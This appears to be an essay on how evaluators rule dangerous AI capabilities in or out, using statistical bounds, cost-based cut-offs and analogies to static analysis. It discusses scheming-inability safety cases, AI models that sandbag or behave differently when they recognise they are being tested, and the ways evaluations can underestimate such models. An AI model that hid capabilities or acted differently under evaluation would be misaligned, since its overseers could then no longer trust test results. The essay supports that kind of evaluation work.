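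Reviewers can test a claim that a capability is necessary for harm by looking for harm that occurred without it. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth as good as the best humans' and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests on proxy tasks indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for severe harm that had required no stealth. They cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update affected 8.5 million Windows systems, and the 2012 failure at the trading firm Knight Capital, in which a bad software deployment sent more than four million orders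 to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both events were accidents, not sabotage. But the CrowdStrike outage still counts against the premise. A single change got past ordinary controls and did enormous damage even though nobody was hiding anything, so a model that fails every stealth test might do the same.

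### Tests that argue for presence

Evaluators can also design a test that is nearly as demanding as the harmful task, so that passing it is strong evidence of the capability. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) proposes one for biology. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a secure lab that resembles a garage lab, and perhaps three months. They would have to find and adapt the protocol, buy the equipment and learn the manual skills themselves. A large advantage for the AI group would strongly support a verdict of "ruled in".

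| Kind of test | Model passes | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Easier than the harmful task and necessary for it | Cannot rule out | Ruled out, if the other premises hold |
| About as hard as the harmful task, so that passing is sufficient | Ruled in | Cannot rule out |

A model that passes the easy test but fails the hard one falls into a gap like the one between Dillig and colleagues' necessary and sufficient conditions.

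In biology this gap has been wide. By early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) recounts. That summer the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of lab tasks. Half used only the internet, and the others also had the leading AI models of the time. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks needed to synthesise a virus, though the AI group did better on 16 of 17 measures. The exam score was therefore poor grounds for "ruled in", but the trial is also poor grounds for "ruled out", because a difference too small to detect among 153 people can still matter and the trial only tested models from mid-2025.

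### Why a rule-out test wears out

A necessary proxy, meaning a test that any dangerous model would pass, can rule out danger only while models fail it. Once models routinely clear its cut-off, it flags every new model, whether or not the model is dangerous. This may happen well before the test is saturated, with scores bunched near the maximum.

The easier the proxy, the safer it is to assume that the harmful task requires it, but the sooner models learn to do it, after which the test can no longer rule them out. Evaluators can switch to a harder proxy, which is a kind of refinement because it removes some harmless models from the set P. But each switch weakens the premise that the harmful task requires the proxy. A model that doesn't know what a virus is made of can't help anyone build one, but a model that can't work out why an expert's experiment failed might still help an amateur whose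 experiment happens to work. The hardest proxy that is certain to be necessary is the harmful task itself, which nobody can run as a test.

Righetti described this succession of tests in 2024, when models already scored in the top 1% on Biology Olympiad questions. On a harder test from the UK AI Safety Institute, they did as well as PhD students who had an hour per question and could look anything up. They were still well below PhD level at troubleshooting lab protocols. Righetti thought models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026, but that many decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify costly measures. In early 2025, o3 matched experts at troubleshooting. Low enough scores would have let Anthropic rule out the AI research threshold in force in February 2026, but it reported that month that Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoff. Anthropic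 therefore based its verdict mainly on staff impressions and a survey of employees.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues expected this in *Safety Cases* (2024). They rated arguments from inability as potentially strong if the developer shows a large margin of safety, but rated their scalability as weak. They reasoned that an AI system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities too.

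A saturated test may still provide some information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes methods that judge the transcripts of a model's attempts instead of its final scores. Comparing transcripts in pairs predicted performance on harder tasks better than the saturated scores did. But when reasoning models arrived in early 2025, the transcript-based methods systematically underestimated them. Underestimation is the worse error in a rule-out test, because an evaluator may wrongly rule out a dangerous capability.

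### What "ruled out" takes for granted

Even if a model fails a proxy task that is necessary for the dangerous capability, the evaluator still has to assume three things to conclude "ruled out". Elicitation must have been adequate, the trials must represent the conditions the verdict covers, and the grading must be correct.

To elicit a model's capabilities, Goemans and colleagues recommend improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning over several rounds until further effort brings little gain. They concede that a government might have better training data than any evaluator, such as a private database of software flaws. In 2024 they thought it very unlikely that models of the time could sandbag. That judgement is less reassuring now, because models are increasingly likely to recognise that they are being tested and to behave differently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*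 (2026).

Trials can be unrepresentative. In the troubleshooting study that Righetti cites, the human experts could use tools and the models could not, which may partly explain the models' low scores. Volunteers in a trial also differ from real attackers in their motivation and the constraints they face. Goemans and colleagues add that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly on. Grading can also lower the model's score if the grader rejects answers that would work, making the model look safer than it is.

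Their template gives no evidence for some of the claims its argument depends on, such as the assumption that evaluators have identified all the key sources of under-elicitation.

Static analysts often work in a similar way. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto, reports that every realistic whole-program analysis tool its authors know of makes some deliberately unsound choices. For example, JavaScript's eval command runs a piece of text as if it were part of the program. The program may assemble that text while it runs, so a sound analyser would have to allow for almost anything. Practical analysers often treat eval as doing nothing unless they can work out the text in advance. The manifesto calls such tools "soundy", meaning that they over-approximate most of the language and under-approximate a few features that experts know to be difficult.

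A "ruled out" verdict is at best soundy, with its premises as the declared exceptions. The manifesto's main complaint also applies to it. Very few large JavaScript programs avoid eval, so an analysis that is sound except for eval may cover hardly any real program. Similarly, "ruled out, provided nobody finds a better way to prompt the model" is worth little if people find better ways every few months. Engineers can at least search a program for eval, but evaluators have no comparable way to check whether a particular model has abilities that the prompts failed to bring out.

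Evaluators can at least keep trying to refute a "ruled out" verdict. *Checkification* tests a static analyser by running a program on a large and varied set of inputs and checking that every observed state lies within the set the analyser computed. One state outside that set proves the analyser wrong. A second team, or people monitoring real use, could look for a counterexample to a "ruled out" verdict in the same way. For new kinds of cyberattack, which no test can anticipate, Goemans and colleagues ask developers for such monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the system offline quickly. They warn that harm may come faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

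### Barnett and Thiergart's objection

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that some assumptions behind evaluations, including these premises, have no adequate justification as long as evaluators judge capability from observed behaviour. In an earlier paper that year, they had called on developers to state and justify such assumptions as part of a safety case.

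They accept that evaluations set lower bounds, since a model that completes a task has at least that ability. A model that answers 60% of one set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on similar questions, but the result may not carry over to other settings, such as real attacks. They deny that evaluations can set upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out everything the model can do. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a 2024 benchmark, then 71% when Google researchers gave it better supporting software, and 100% with repeated attempts. A model might also narrowly fail every component of a dangerous task but pick up what it lacks from material supplied while it works.

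They also reject using current results to clear future models. Developers test for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and assume that a model without the precursors can be scaled up safely until the next test. The assumption fails if the dangerous ability follows the precursor sooner than expected and arrives before the next test. It also fails if both arrive together, for example because one improvement in training produces both.

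The argument conflicts with Righetti's view that a model which fails the tests is "probably safe". Righetti relies on the tests being much easier than making a weapon. If they are, a failure is reassuring even when elicitation was poor, because a model that could make a weapon would fail only if the evaluators had missed much of its capability. Barnett and Thiergart would answer that nobody knows how much the evaluators missed. The disagreement is about whether the gap in difficulty between the tests and real harm is larger than the gap in capability left by poor elicitation, and the answer may differ from one threshold to another.

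Barnett and Thiergart left room for a weaker upper bound on misuse, where evaluators need to consider only what humans can get out of a model, not its full potential. If evaluators have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without refusals and the right to fine-tune it, their failure to bring out a capability is evidence about what attackers can do. This holds only if the developer keeps the model's weights from being stolen, since attackers who had them would have the same advantages. Barnett and Thiergart considered such a bound feasible in principle, and easier to establish for amateurs than for states, but thought that evaluations at the time fell well short. They saw no equivalent for a misaligned model acting on its own, since the model might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

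Later work mostly supports them. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) still find that evaluators readily show what a model can do but rarely give rigorous evidence of what it can't. They offer a partial remedy, a statistical test of whether a model's true success rate is below a chosen safety limit. The test sets an upper bound, but only for the setup that the evaluators tried. A better prompt changes the success rate itself, and running more trials with the old prompt can't account for that. On one automated research test, for example, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 achieved more than twice as much with an experimental software setup as with the standard one.

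Barrett and colleagues reached a similar view from safety engineering. They asked whether DeepMind's results would be more likely if its claims were true than if they were false. The stealth results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini does not reliably match top humans at stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks this ability in the setting where it would be deployed. They doubt that behavioural tests alone can justify a high-stakes deployment of a model whose inner workings are opaque.

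Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right that no evaluation bounds everything a model could ever do, but the three-verdict scheme does not need such a bound. "Ruled out" can mean that a stated kind of attacker, with stated tools, could not get the dangerous capability from the model before a stated date. Evaluators can support that claim with evidence, though much less often than developers would like.

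### No proof, and a moving target

When Astrée finds a program safe, the result depends on a proof that no step of the analysis leaves out a possible value. Nobody has a comparable chain of reasoning from the arithmetic inside a neural network to whether it can "significantly help" someone make a weapon. That phrase is also too vague to compute with, unlike "the denominator is zero". An evaluator can calculate an error rate for the part of the verdict that depends on sampling, but the rest depends on judgement about the premises.

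Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim in a safety case a probability and carrying them through the argument. Barrett and colleagues considered numerical measures for DeepMind's evidence but did not report any for the main argument, because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two team members who weighed the evidence found that the exercise helped their own thinking but that the outputs were "not directly useful".

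A proof about a program also stays true as long as the program and the proof's stated assumptions do not change, but a verdict about a model can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because people build better tools around it. Successor models pose a harder problem because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, a developer deliberately tries to give its next model many of the abilities whose absence the safety case relies on.

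Static analysis adds little to the premises of a safety case, since a good one already states its assumptions and lists the ways it could fail. But a safety case that fails is usually treated as an argument that didn't work, and there is pressure to patch it, whereas "maybe" is an ordinary result in static analysis. Every program starts as a "maybe", and anyone who wants to call it "safe" has to prove it. An evaluator who adopts that rule cannot clear a model just because a test found nothing. The history of Astrée also shows how to get fewer "maybes" honestly, by adding information without lowering the standard of proof.

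The analogy becomes harmful if it leads people to treat a "ruled out" verdict as a proof. It also cannot help a developer whose model passes every plausible necessary proxy, because no test of that kind can then return "ruled out". The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that arguments from inability would fail within a year. Developers who can't argue from inability have to argue that their safeguards would stop a model that may well be capable of serious harm, and they need tests of the safeguards to support that claim.

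## Writing the verdict rule and setting its two cut-offs

If every model starts as "cannot rule out", an evaluator needs a rule for when the evidence is strong enough to change that verdict. To write the rule, the evaluator turns a threshold described in words into a claim about a number, then decides how far below or above that number the results must be.

### From a description to a testable claim

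*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn a feared harm into a test. In its running example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official is concerned only with the next year, a single jurisdiction and insiders, meaning developers who already work for the organisation they attack. Insiders can program and know their own network, so help with either adds little. But they may not know how to move from one machine to more important ones without setting off an alarm. The threshold Gekker and colleagues suggest is that the system can generate malicious code that makes this move "undetected with high probability by standard security solutions".

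An evaluator still can't test that claim, because it doesn't say how high a "high probability" is or which products count as "standard". A testable claim states who attacks, with what tools, against which defences, and how often they succeed. For example, a developer with ordinary access, using this model and a stated set of tools, could get code past two named security products in at least 10% of attempts. The official has to choose the 10% threshold, perhaps judging that an insider would take a one-in-ten chance but not a much smaller one.

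Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be reasonably convenient to measure, and crossing it should make the feared harm more likely. Experts who see the same results should also agree on whether a model has crossed it, which they call crucial. The phrase "significantly help" in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold doesn't meet this last condition, since Anthropic itself finds it hard to say whether a model has crossed the threshold.

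### The three-region rule

Suppose the evaluator lets the model attempt the task 50 times on a practice network and counts the successes. The true success rate is the share that would succeed in an unlimited number of attempts. From the 50 attempts, the evaluator can calculate bounds on that rate. With a one-sided error of 5%, the upper bound is the true rate at which the observed count or a lower one would occur only 5% of the time, and the lower bound is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would occur only 5% of the time.

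| Where the bounds lie | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The upper bound is below the cut-off | Ruled out |
| The lower bound is above the cut-off | Ruled in |
| Anything else | Cannot rule out |

For a cut-off of 10% and 50 trials, the rule gives these results:

| Successes | Observed rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 5.8% | Ruled out |
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 9.1% | Ruled out |
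| 2 | 4% | 0.7% | 12.1% | Cannot rule out |
| 9 | 18% | 9.7% | 29.3% | Cannot rule out |
| 10 | 20% | 11.3% | 31.6% | Ruled in |

So 0 or 1 successes rule the capability out, 2 to 9 leave the question open, and 10 or more rule it in. A success rate of 4% doesn't rule the capability out, because a model with a true rate at the 10% cut-off would do that badly or worse about 11% of the time. The evaluator wrongly rules out the capability in such a model 3.4% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, half the cut-off, the evaluator rules the capability out only 28% of the time. More trials would raise that share.

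The single rate of 10% gives two cut-offs on the count, 1 and 10. An evaluator can also start from two rates. The lower rate should be one that any dangerous model would exceed, perhaps reduced further by a safety margin, and the upper rate one that only a dangerous model would reach. If the evaluator uses 10% to rule the capability out and 30% to rule it in, ruling it in takes 21 successes in 50, and 2 to 20 successes leave the question open. An easy proxy task can support only the lower cut-off.

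The rule also has to cover runs that produce no answer. Suppose five of the 50 attempts crash and the other 45 include one success. If the evaluator counts the crashes as failures, the result is 1 in 50 and the verdict is "ruled out". If the evaluator drops them, the result is 1 in 45, the upper bound rises just above 10%, and the verdict is "cannot rule out". Counting crashes as failures makes the model look safer without any evidence, so the rule should require the evaluator to repeat or drop those runs.

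### Why the rule comes before the results

An evaluator who chooses the cut-off after seeing an upper bound of 12% can pick 15% and report "ruled out", or pick 10% and report "cannot rule out". Either cut-off might be defensible, but the stated error rate no longer holds. The same happens if the evaluator keeps testing until a batch rules the capability out. For a model with a true rate of exactly 10%, one batch of 50 trials wrongly rules the capability out 3.4% of the time. An evaluator who runs up to five batches and reports the best one wrongly rules it out 16% of the time.

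Choices about the analysis can also change whether a result is significant. The Active Site trial compared novices in a biology laboratory with and without AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a difference that just misses the usual standard of significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant, at 80% and 63% (P = 0.025). The researchers reported both results and had registered their main outcome in advance, so readers can see that neither was the main test. Without registration, a team could have published whichever result it preferred.

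Developers have changed thresholds and cut-offs between models. In April 2026, Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" of its CB-2 threshold, its model Claude Mythos Preview and many others already gave "significant help" to the relevant threat actors. The company said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording, which it did in May. Anthropic settled the meaning of the threshold while judging a model against it, though the revision may well be an improvement. Gekker and colleagues warn against this because a dispute about a threshold does far less damage during design than during the final assessment.

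One of Anthropic's numerical cut-offs has also moved. In May 2025, a model reached the threshold on the test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening if it fully succeeded for at least one pathogen against multiple screening methods. By September 2026, Anthropic was using a ten-pathogen standard, under which Mythos 5.1's single success did not count even as low concern. In 2025, the same result would at least have counted as "close". Anthropic's doubts about the grading were a reason to give the test less weight, but a reader of only the newer document would not know that the threshold had risen.

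The same 2026 document also gives an example of good practice. On a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic found that two new measures separated recent models better than the original measures did. It reported the new measures but kept applying its benchmarks to the original ones, so the results stayed comparable with those of earlier models and the human participants.

A fixed rule can miss a danger that nobody foresaw, which is one reason Anthropic moved away from prespecified tests in 2024. The evaluator can allow for this by letting unplanned observations, such as a surprising transcript, change "ruled out" to "cannot rule out", while requiring a new test for the reverse change. The rule may be too sensitive to publish in advance, since it can describe how to test for weapons skills. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that national AI safety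 institutes keep access-controlled registers and review each protocol before data collection begins.

### Why "no significant difference" is not absence

In a human uplift study, researchers compare people who attempt a task with an AI model to people who attempt it without the model. The usual significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the model made no difference. If the data would not be surprising enough, the researchers report "no significant difference". This result is likely if the model doesn't help, but also if it helps and the study is too small to show it.

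An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers assume that a difference large enough to matter exists, and they need evidence to reject that assumption. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes the procedure. Before the study, the researchers declare a margin, the largest difference they would call "the same". They then compute a confidence interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides. A non-inferiority test checks only one side. In medicine, it may show that a cheaper drug is not worse than the standard one by more than the margin.

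Uplift studies mostly need a one-sided test, because an AI model that makes would-be attackers worse at their task is not a concern. Researchers check whether the upper limit of the interval lies below the smallest uplift that would matter (the margin). *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares automated decision methods, uses the same construction. It tests at a one-sided level of 2.5%, which is equivalent to requiring that the upper limit of the ordinary 95% interval lie below the margin. This test applies the "ruled out" half of the three-region rule to a difference between groups.

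An equivalence test can also be inconclusive. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), two training methods differed by 0.0056 on average, within the margin of 0.01. But the interval for that difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043, so the data were compatible with both equivalence and differences large enough to matter, and the test established neither.

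Two studies of novices in biology show how far significance and the verdict can come apart. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of 77 people with AI models (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without them (6.6%) completed the core laboratory tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code at a computer. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Applying the rule to each interval, with cut-offs of a doubling and a fivefold increase, gives:

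| Study | Significant? | 95% interval | Is there an uplift of 2× or more? | Of 5× or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | No | 0.24–2.62 | Cannot rule out | Ruled out |
| Computer-based tasks | Yes | 2.63–6.87 | Ruled in | Cannot rule out |

The laboratory result was not significant, but it still rules out a fivefold uplift, though not a doubling, for those tasks and the models of mid-2025. The computer-based result was highly significant but does not rule out a fivefold uplift. The two ratios also measure different things. An odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds here to a ratio of accuracies of only about 3.4, so the rule has to specify the measure as well as the number.

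Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold uplift as their example of the smallest effect that would raise safety concerns. They argue that uplift studies should invert the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. A study should have at least 95% power, that is, a 95% chance of detecting such an effect if it exists, and a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. If the result is not significant, the researchers should run an equivalence test before drawing any conclusion about safety.

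By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a much stricter error rate, 0.5%, for new claims that AI caused an effect. The two recommendations conflict in a scheme with two verdicts, because demanding more proof of danger means declaring more dangerous models safe. They are compatible in a scheme with three, because a strict standard for "ruled in" moves doubtful cases to "cannot rule out" rather than "ruled out". In the 50-trial example, lowering the rule-in error rate to 0.5% raises the number of successes needed to rule in the capability from 10 to 12 and doesn't change the rule-out cut-off.

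The ratio of success rates can mislead when the group without AI rarely succeeds. If nobody in that group succeeds but someone with AI does, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. In a small study, this would often be a false alarm. With ten people in each group and a true success rate of 5% in both, about 24% of studies would have no success without AI and at least one with it. The evaluator should therefore apply the cut-off to a bound on the ratio, or to the difference between the rates, which is always finite.

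*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, rejects this approach and concludes that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies. It argues instead for a rich description of how people work with the AI system, on the grounds that regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" choice. The paper is right that a small trial will usually end in "cannot rule out", and a description of where people got stuck is then more useful than a P value. But once a developer's policy attaches safeguards to a threshold, somebody has to make a go/no-go choice, and without a rule that person can read the description either way.

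### Separate cut-offs in practice

Anthropic used separate cut-offs for ruling in and ruling out when it tested Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% counted towards ruling out the threshold that then triggered ASL-3 protections, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and a score in between meant that more evaluation was needed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task, above the upper cut-off, and 0.72 on the other, between the two. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635. Anthropic correctly wrote that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in cut-off, but both scores were also above the rule-out cut-off, so they did not count towards ruling the threshold out.

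The company also ran an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Its threat analysis suggested that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. People with internet access alone scored 25% ± 13%, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. The uplift was 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Both figures are below 2.8, but Anthropic cleared only Sonnet 4 on this test. It judged the Opus 4 result so close to 2.8 that it was "unable to rule out" the threshold.

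The three-region rule gives the same answers. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% upper bound on the uplift is about 2.3 for Sonnet 4 and about 3.4 for Opus 4, so only Sonnet 4's is below 2.8. Anthropic seems to have reached by judgement the verdicts a written rule would have required, but another evaluator with the same data could have cited 2.53 and declared a pass.

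A cut-off that depends on the previous model is less reliable, because a series of small increases can pass any level without any model failing the test. On a set of "creative biology" questions, Anthropic had no human baseline and took a score on par with its previous model as weak evidence for ruling out. It recognised the risk that "gradual changes mask the crossing of important thresholds", so it did not treat the test as strong evidence for ruling out its next threshold.

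Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds", which it sets below its capability levels, work like a lower cut-off. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, notes in a comparison of developers that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for one level of help with cyberattacks without reaching the level itself. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes tiers of warning between Anthropic's thresholds so that outsiders can follow decisions in the grey area. Such tiers would describe more levels of ability without reducing the uncertainty about which level a model has reached, and each tier would need its own pair of cut-offs.

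Anthropic has since moved away from its paired cut-offs. In the system card for Mythos Preview, it said it would put less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out" and more on its overall judgement of risk. By September 2026, it described the 0.80 on the virology tasks as marking "notable" capability and gave no lower cut-off. Without one, readers cannot tell what score would have counted in favour of ruling the capability out, although lower cut-offs do become less useful as models improve.

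### Deriving cut-offs from costs

How much evidence to demand depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a missed failure costs C_miss, a false alarm costs C_false, and a correct decision costs nothing extra. Let q be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has the capability. If the developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards, the expected cost is q × C_miss. If the developer treats the model as capable, the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_false. Treating it as capable is cheaper when

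q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/101, or about 1%.

With only two actions there is no middle region. C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise printed characters, worked out when a machine should reject an unclear character and pass it to a person. It should do so whenever the loss from rejecting is smaller than the expected loss from its best guess. For an AI model, the equivalent of rejecting is to apply safeguards for now and test further. The loss from doing this, d, can be much lower than C_false, because temporary safeguards hinder users for weeks, while a mistaken "capable" verdict may hinder them for as long as the model is in use.

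The third action has the lowest expected loss when d is less than both q × C_miss and (1 − q) × C_false, that is, when q is between d/C_miss and 1 − d/C_false. With C_miss = 100, C_false = 1 and d = 0.2, the developer should release the model if q is below 0.2%, conclude "capable" if q is above 80%, and otherwise safeguard the model and test further.

| C_miss | C_false | d | Release below | Conclude "capable" above | Cut-off with two actions |
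|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 80% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02% | 80% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05% | 95% | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 50% | 1% |

Making further testing less burdensome widens the middle region at both ends. If d rises to about 0.99 in this example, the region disappears, and the developer might as well decide at once. The calculation assumes that the temporary safeguards stop all of the harm. If they don't, waiting is less attractive than it looks here.

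These cut-offs apply to the probability that the model is capable, which the three-region rule does not supply. A 5% error rate means that a model at the cut-off would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a model that passes is dangerous also depends on how likely that was before the test. An evaluator might start with a 20% chance that the model succeeds in 10% of attempts and an 80% chance that it succeeds in only 1%. One success in 50 trials would lower the 20% to 2.3%, and no successes would lower it to 0.21%. Both results count as "ruled out" at the 5% level, but neither probability is below the 0.2% at which the developer should release the model.

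So the customary 5% is too lenient given these consequences of error, unless the evaluator already had good reason to think the capability unlikely. A rule-out error rate of 0.5% would be better, but 50 trials could then never rule anything out, since a model with a true rate of 10% fails all 50 attempts slightly more than 0.5% of the time. It still makes sense to write the verdict rule in terms of bounds and error rates, because two evaluators with different initial opinions will then reach the same verdict from the same data. The consequences of each error guide the choice of error rate, which can be stricter for ruling out than for ruling in.

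### A scoring scheme that rewards "unknown"

The annual software verification competition SV-COMP uses such penalties. It runs program-checking tools on thousands of programs for which the organisers have recorded the expected answer. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists the nonzero scores, which have been the same since 2021. *Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer, 2024) states that "unknown" earns 0.

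| | Tool answers "safe" | Tool answers "unsafe" | Tool answers "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program is safe | +2 | −16 | 0 |
| The program is unsafe | −32 | +1 | 0 |

A tool loses 32 points for missing an error, twice as many as for a false alarm. Let q be the probability that a program is unsafe. Answering "safe" earns 2(1 − q) − 32q on average, which is positive only if q is below 1/17, or 5.9%. Answering "unsafe" earns q − 16(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is above 16/17, or 94.1%. Between these cut-offs, a tool does best to answer "unknown". If the rules did not allow that answer, it would do best to answer "unsafe" whenever q exceeded 35%, and many of those answers would be wrong.

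Infer's results in 2026 show the effect of the penalties, though its developers did not take part that year. In the category for proving that a program never reaches an error, Infer scored −131,447 points against a maximum of 23,331, according to the results page of SV-COMP (2026). It scored −104,028 on one group of 6,789 programs in that category, all of which were safe. Each false alarm loses 16 points, so Infer must have raised more than 6,500 of them in that group. A tool that answered "unknown" every time would have scored zero.

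In most categories of SV-COMP, a competition for software verification tools, a correct answer earns points only if the tool supplies a "witness", a record of its reasoning or of the path to the error, and a second tool confirms it. An answer of "unknown" needs no witness. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* applies that label whenever a tool cannot decide, crashes, or runs out of time or memory, so a tool that breaks down never gets credit for judging a program safe. Evaluators of AI models could adopt both practices by asking for supporting evidence only for definite verdicts and not counting a failed run as a sign of safety.

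Capability evaluators cannot copy SV-COMP's scoring. Its organisers can deduct 32 points because they know which programs contain errors. Nobody has a list of AI models with their true capabilities, and a developer that wrongly clears a model may not find out until someone misuses it.

### When nobody can estimate the costs

One objection is that nobody can say how much harm a pandemic caused with an AI model's help would do, or how to compare deaths with delayed research, so the cut-offs may only make guesses about harm look precise.

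The objection does not affect the upper cut-off, 1 − d/C_false, because the cost of a miss does not appear in it. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of d, the cost of temporary safeguards and further testing, to C_false, the cost of unnecessary permanent safeguards. Both are ordinary costs that a developer can estimate from lost customers, blocked requests and staff time.

The lower cut-off, d/C_miss, depends on the cost of a catastrophe, and a developer that doesn't estimate this cost still assumes a limit on it by releasing a model. For example, a developer that releases a model it believes has a 5% chance of being dangerous is acting as if a miss costs at most 20 times as much as a period of safeguards and testing. Stating the ratio lets other people dispute it. An evaluator can also work with a range. If d is 0.2 and C_miss lies anywhere between 100 and 10,000, the release cut-off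 lies between 0.2% and 0.002%. A model with a 3% chance of being dangerous fails at every point in the range, so the evaluator doesn't need a more precise estimate of C_miss. If the chance is 0.05%, the decision depends on which value of C_miss is used, and the evaluator should report this.

The objection is strongest at the bottom of that range. No capability test can justify a probability as low as 0.002%, because the evaluator's uncertainty about elicitation, grading and the proxy task is far greater. Anyone who considers a miss that harmful has to either keep safeguards in place whatever the test results, or base their confidence on something other than the model's failure on tests.

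A false alarm mostly harms the developer and its customers, while a miss mostly harms the public. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore set C_miss too low and the release cut-off too high, even if its statistics are correct. That is a reason for someone outside the company to set the ratio, or at least for the company to publish it before testing begins.

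## How many trials it takes to rule a capability out

An evaluator who has chosen a cut-off and an error rate can calculate how many trials the test needs. Ruling a capability out takes the fewest trials when the model fails all of them.

### When the model never succeeds

Suppose the model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and one attempt has no effect on the next. It then fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the smaller that probability, and the upper bound is the value of p at which it falls to 5%:

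(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant has had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The approximation is poor for very small tests. After five failures in five attempts, the exact bound is 45%, but 3/n gives 60%.

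*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) uses the exact formula to bound the false-positive rate of an evaluation method. In a control condition, none of 20 components crossed the method's threshold for reporting a signal. This gives an upper bound of 13.9%, below the 20% limit the researchers had set beforehand, so they recorded "safety confirmed". They claim only that the false-positive rate is below the bound under the conditions they sampled. With a limit of 10%, the same result would have been inconclusive.

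Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean trials that a given cut-off requires. The table also shows how many trials the evaluator needs if the rule allows one success, and how many clean trials a stricter error rate requires.

| Success rate to exclude | Clean trials, 5% error | Trials with one success allowed, 5% error | Clean trials, 0.5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 51 |
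| 5% | 59 | 93 | 104 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 528 |
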